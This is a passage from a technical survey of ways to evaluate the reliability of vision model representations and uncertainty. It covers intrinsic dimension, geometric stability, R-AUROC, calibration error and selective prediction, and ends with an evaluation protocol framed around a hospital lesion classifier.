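| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | −0.66 | −0.88 | −0.62 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | (−0.23) | −0.73 | (0.28) |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | (−0.11) | −0.52 | (0.17) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | (−0.19) | (0.28) | (−0.09) |

The relation between intrinsic dimension and accuracy is strong for flowers and general objects but weak for scenes and satellite images. It was significant on only three datasets among supervised models and on two among ResNets. The ImageNet results also deserve caution because most of the models had used ImageNet in training. Model size does not fully explain the pattern, since intrinsic dimension still predicted accuracy on five of the six datasets after Arputharaj and colleagues adjusted for the number of parameters.

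Several other measures depended on something besides the quality of the representation. RankMe, which estimates how many directions a representation uses, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. Only one of these correlations was still significantly positive after the score was divided by the number of dimensions, so the original score may largely have reflected the width of the representation. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, had a correlation of up to 0.55 with the accuracy of the linear head. Most of its correlations disappeared when Arputharaj and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, and they attribute these correlations to the numerical method for fitting the linear head.

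Self-Cluster, a measure of clustering, worked very well for self-supervised models, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91 on five datasets, but its correlations for supervised models were not significant on any of them. Many self-supervised methods deliberately spread representations out, which ordinary supervised training does not aim to do. This difference is another reason not to assume that Park and colleagues' correlations also hold for supervised models.

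Poor encoders can also score well on intrinsic dimension. An encoder that recorded only a photograph's brightness would have an intrinsic dimension of one, lower than that of almost any useful encoder. More importantly for reliability, Arputharaj and colleagues compared the measures only with accuracy, not with failures under shift. A measure that predicts accuracy well can save a developer the cost of labels, but it doesn't necessarily provide any information beyond what accuracy provides.

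### Geometric stability

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a score meant to differ from both accuracy and the usual comparisons between models. The score measures whether different parts of a representation vector contain the same information about which inputs are similar. The method randomly splits the coordinates into two halves, computes the distances between all pairs of inputs using each half, and calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits.

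Rescaling the representation doesn't change this score, but rotating it can. Suppose each representation has the form $(u, v, u, v)$. The first two coordinates and the last two give identical distances, so this split has a correlation of 1. A rotation can turn the vector into $(\sqrt{2}u, \sqrt{2}v, 0, 0)$, and the second half of the same split then contains only zeros. In one of Raju's demonstrations, a rotation reduced the score from 0.903 to nearly zero. Any linear head could undo that rotation, so the drop in score doesn't reflect a change in what the model can predict.

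Raju deliberately made the score depend on the coordinates, because researchers sometimes analyse only a subset of a representation's coordinates and need to know whether another subset would give the same answer. On five of six datasets, linear probes trained on random subsets varied less when the score was higher, after Raju adjusted for how well the representation suited the task. How well it suited the task mattered on all six.

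The score would be misleading as a general measure of reliability. DINOv2, a self-supervised model whose representations work well on many tasks, scored in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models on five of the six datasets. But a vector that repeated two irrelevant numbers 256 times each would score close to 1.

### Uncertainty about a representation

An encoder can output an uncertainty along with each representation. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) proposes testing these uncertainties by checking whether each test image belongs to the same class as the image with the nearest representation. The score, R-AUROC, is the probability that a random image whose nearest neighbour has a different class gets a higher uncertainty than a random image whose nearest neighbour has the same class. It would be 0.5 if the uncertainties were assigned at random.

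The test needs class labels for the test images, but those classes may be absent from the encoder's training data. Kirchhof trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them on three other image collections, of birds, cars and products. This test is more demanding than checking whether uncertainty rises when an image is cropped. Kirchhof rejected the cropping check as a main measure because a method designed to pass it could easily do so.

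Kirchhof also compared R-AUROC with human judgement on five datasets in which several people had labelled each image. Models with a higher R-AUROC tended to assign higher uncertainty to images that people disagreed about (rank correlation 0.80).

An encoder that gives every image the same uncertainty gets an R-AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. But R-AUROC measures only how well the uncertainty identifies errors. If an encoder places 70% of images next to the wrong class and assigns exactly those images the highest uncertainty, its R-AUROC is a perfect 1. The share of images whose nearest neighbour is of the right class must therefore be reported too. The two goals can also conflict in training. In 15 of 22 combinations of method and network, settings that improved one tended to worsen the other. Kirchhof later avoided the conflict by training a small uncertainty module without letting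 it change the encoder.

These uncertainties mostly reflect ambiguity in the image. They rose when Kirchhof blurred, cropped or partly covered the images, but were no higher overall on unfamiliar datasets than on the training data. Kirchhof considers this an advantage, because a general increase on new data could hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images. In the lesion example, such a model might flag a blurred photograph but not that the whole clinic uses an unfamiliar camera, so a hospital would need to check for that separately.

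A training objective can make an encoder's uncertainties correct in a precise sense, but Yang's does not ensure this. In Kirchhof's theory, images arise from hidden vectors through a process that loses information, so several vectors could have produced the same blurred image. Kirchhof proves that a self-supervised loss is lowest only when the encoder gives the true distribution over those vectors, up to a rotation of the whole space. The proof assumes that the true distribution belongs to the family the encoder uses. In a simulation where the true distribution was known, the result still held approximately when some assumptions failed. Nobody can observe the hidden vectors for photographs of real lesions, so a test on labels remains necessary.

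### What calibration error rewards

Calibration error and selective accuracy meet the second requirement because they depend only on predictions. The main flaw of the expected calibration error, apart from its dependence on bins and sample size, is that a model can improve it by discarding information.

Model B from the first section is right on all 800 photographs to which it gives a confidence of 0.99, and on half of the 200 to which it gives 0.98. A popular correction, histogram binning, replaces every confidence in a bin with the share of correct answers in that bin. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 photographs fall into the top bin and get a confidence of 0.90. The calibration error falls to zero, but the hospital can no longer pick out the 200 doubtful photographs. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot warn against using histogram binning for selective prediction. They cite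 experiments in which it consistently worsened the ranking of right and wrong answers.

Calibration error can also be low overall when the confidence is badly wrong for one group of patients. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that an organisation can cause this deliberately, manipulating a model's uncertainty to deny people service while keeping its accuracy high. For instance, the model could be right about 95% of a group's cases but report a confidence of only 0.55, so that it declines to answer them. The thesis proposes calibration audits combined with cryptographic proof that the audited model is the one in use. An audit can expose the manipulation only if its data include the people affected.

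### Separating a good ranking from high accuracy

A common summary of selective prediction averages the selective classification gap over all answered shares. The average still depends on accuracy. If a model with accuracy $a$ ranks its answers at random, its accuracy stays at $a$ however many it answers, and integrating the difference from the perfect ordering gives

$$\int_0^a (1-a)\,ds + \int_a^1 \Big(\frac{a}{s} - a\Big)\,ds = -a \ln a$$

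At 99% accuracy, this gap is 0.010. At 80% accuracy, it is 0.179, and a model whose confidence removes nine tenths of it still has a gap of 0.018. The 99% model therefore gets the better score even though its confidence is meaningless. Dividing the average gap by $-a \ln a$ fixes the comparison, because the result is 1 for a random ranking and 0 for a perfect one at any accuracy. Model A then scores 1, and Model B, whose errors are spread evenly over its 200 least confident answers, scores about 0.06.

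Some researchers instead use the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. This also hides differences that matter. Suppose two models each give ten answers and get eight right. Model E's errors are its most and least confident answers, and model F's are its fifth and sixth most confident. Both models score 0.5. But if a hospital uses only the four most confident answers, model E is right on 75% of them and model F on 100%. If it uses the nine most confident, model E is right on 89% and model F on 78%. A hospital should therefore look at the selective accuracy for the share of cases it plans to let the model answer.

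These numbers may not hold elsewhere. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap widened as they made image corruptions more severe, and also when a tumour classifier was used at a new hospital. A good ranking on familiar data is therefore weak evidence about the ranking after a shift.

They also describe a test that can help separate the encoder from the head. The test trains a second model to predict, from the representation, whether the first model's answer will be right. If the second model identifies errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the encoder contains information about errors that the head's confidence does not reflect. In their experiments, the models that could reliably predict their own errors were ensembles and models trained with a method that relabels uncertain examples. The test requires labels but not a new encoder.

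### A protocol for the four conditions

No single score meets all five requirements, so a developer needs a small set of results for each condition. The table below combines the measures that the objections above did not rule out with the controls that some of the earlier experiments lacked.

| Condition | What to vary | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed inputs | The type and size of the change, including one type that the developer never used in training and some changes that alter the right answer | The trained encoder and head, and the original test photographs | Accuracy before and after; right answers that became wrong and wrong ones that became right; worst-case accuracy and the attack used; agreement with the new label where the answer changes |
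| Incomplete labels | The share of examples with labels, the size of the candidate sets, and how often a set omits the right label | The photographs, the architecture, the training budget, and a test set with confirmed labels | Accuracy on confirmed labels; calibration error with the bins and sample size; selective accuracy; how the developer chose the settings |
| False structural information | The shares of false and missing links separately, with both random and systematic errors | The labels, the architecture, and the number of links when comparing real with random structure | Accuracy, calibration error and selective accuracy beside those of a model without structure and a model with random structure |
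| Distribution shift | The hospital, camera, time period and disease prevalence, one at a time where possible | The trained model at first; then the encoder alone, with a head retrained on confirmed labels from the new source | Results for each source separately; the share of inputs the model answers; how much accuracy the new head recovers on photographs it was not trained on |

For all four conditions, the developer should train several models that differ only in their random seeds and report the spread. Such runs can differ so much, as they did in the Waterbirds experiment, that a single run could easily make the wrong method look better.

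Anyone adding a new reliability score to the table can first try it on four artificial encoders: one that multiplies the original representations by 0.1, one that stretches them in a single direction, one that is constant, and one that records only brightness. The score should stay the same for the first two when the head is adjusted to match, and the constant and brightness encoders should get no credit. The test takes minutes and needs hardly any new data.

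Testing whether the score predicts anything beyond accuracy takes a collection of models. Let $R$ be the score, measured on familiar data. The developer can add it to the line that Miller and colleagues fitted,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}) + b + c\,R$$

estimate $a$, $b$ and $c$ on some shifts, and predict accuracy on a shift that played no part in designing $R$ or fitting the line. If the predictions are no better than with $c = 0$, the score has added nothing there. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between $R$ and the remaining variation, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 85 independent models. Copies that differ only in their seeds are not independent, so Arputharaj and colleagues grouped similar models together when they estimated their uncertainty.

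The number of confirmed diagnoses limits how much of this a hospital can do. If it divides 1,000 of them among ten test conditions, an accuracy near 90% is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in each. With two conditions the uncertainty is under 3 points, so it may be better to test only the most likely changes, such as a new camera. Without any confirmed diagnoses from the new source, the hospital can still report how many answers change under blur and how many photographs the model declines, but it has to leave the accuracy blank.
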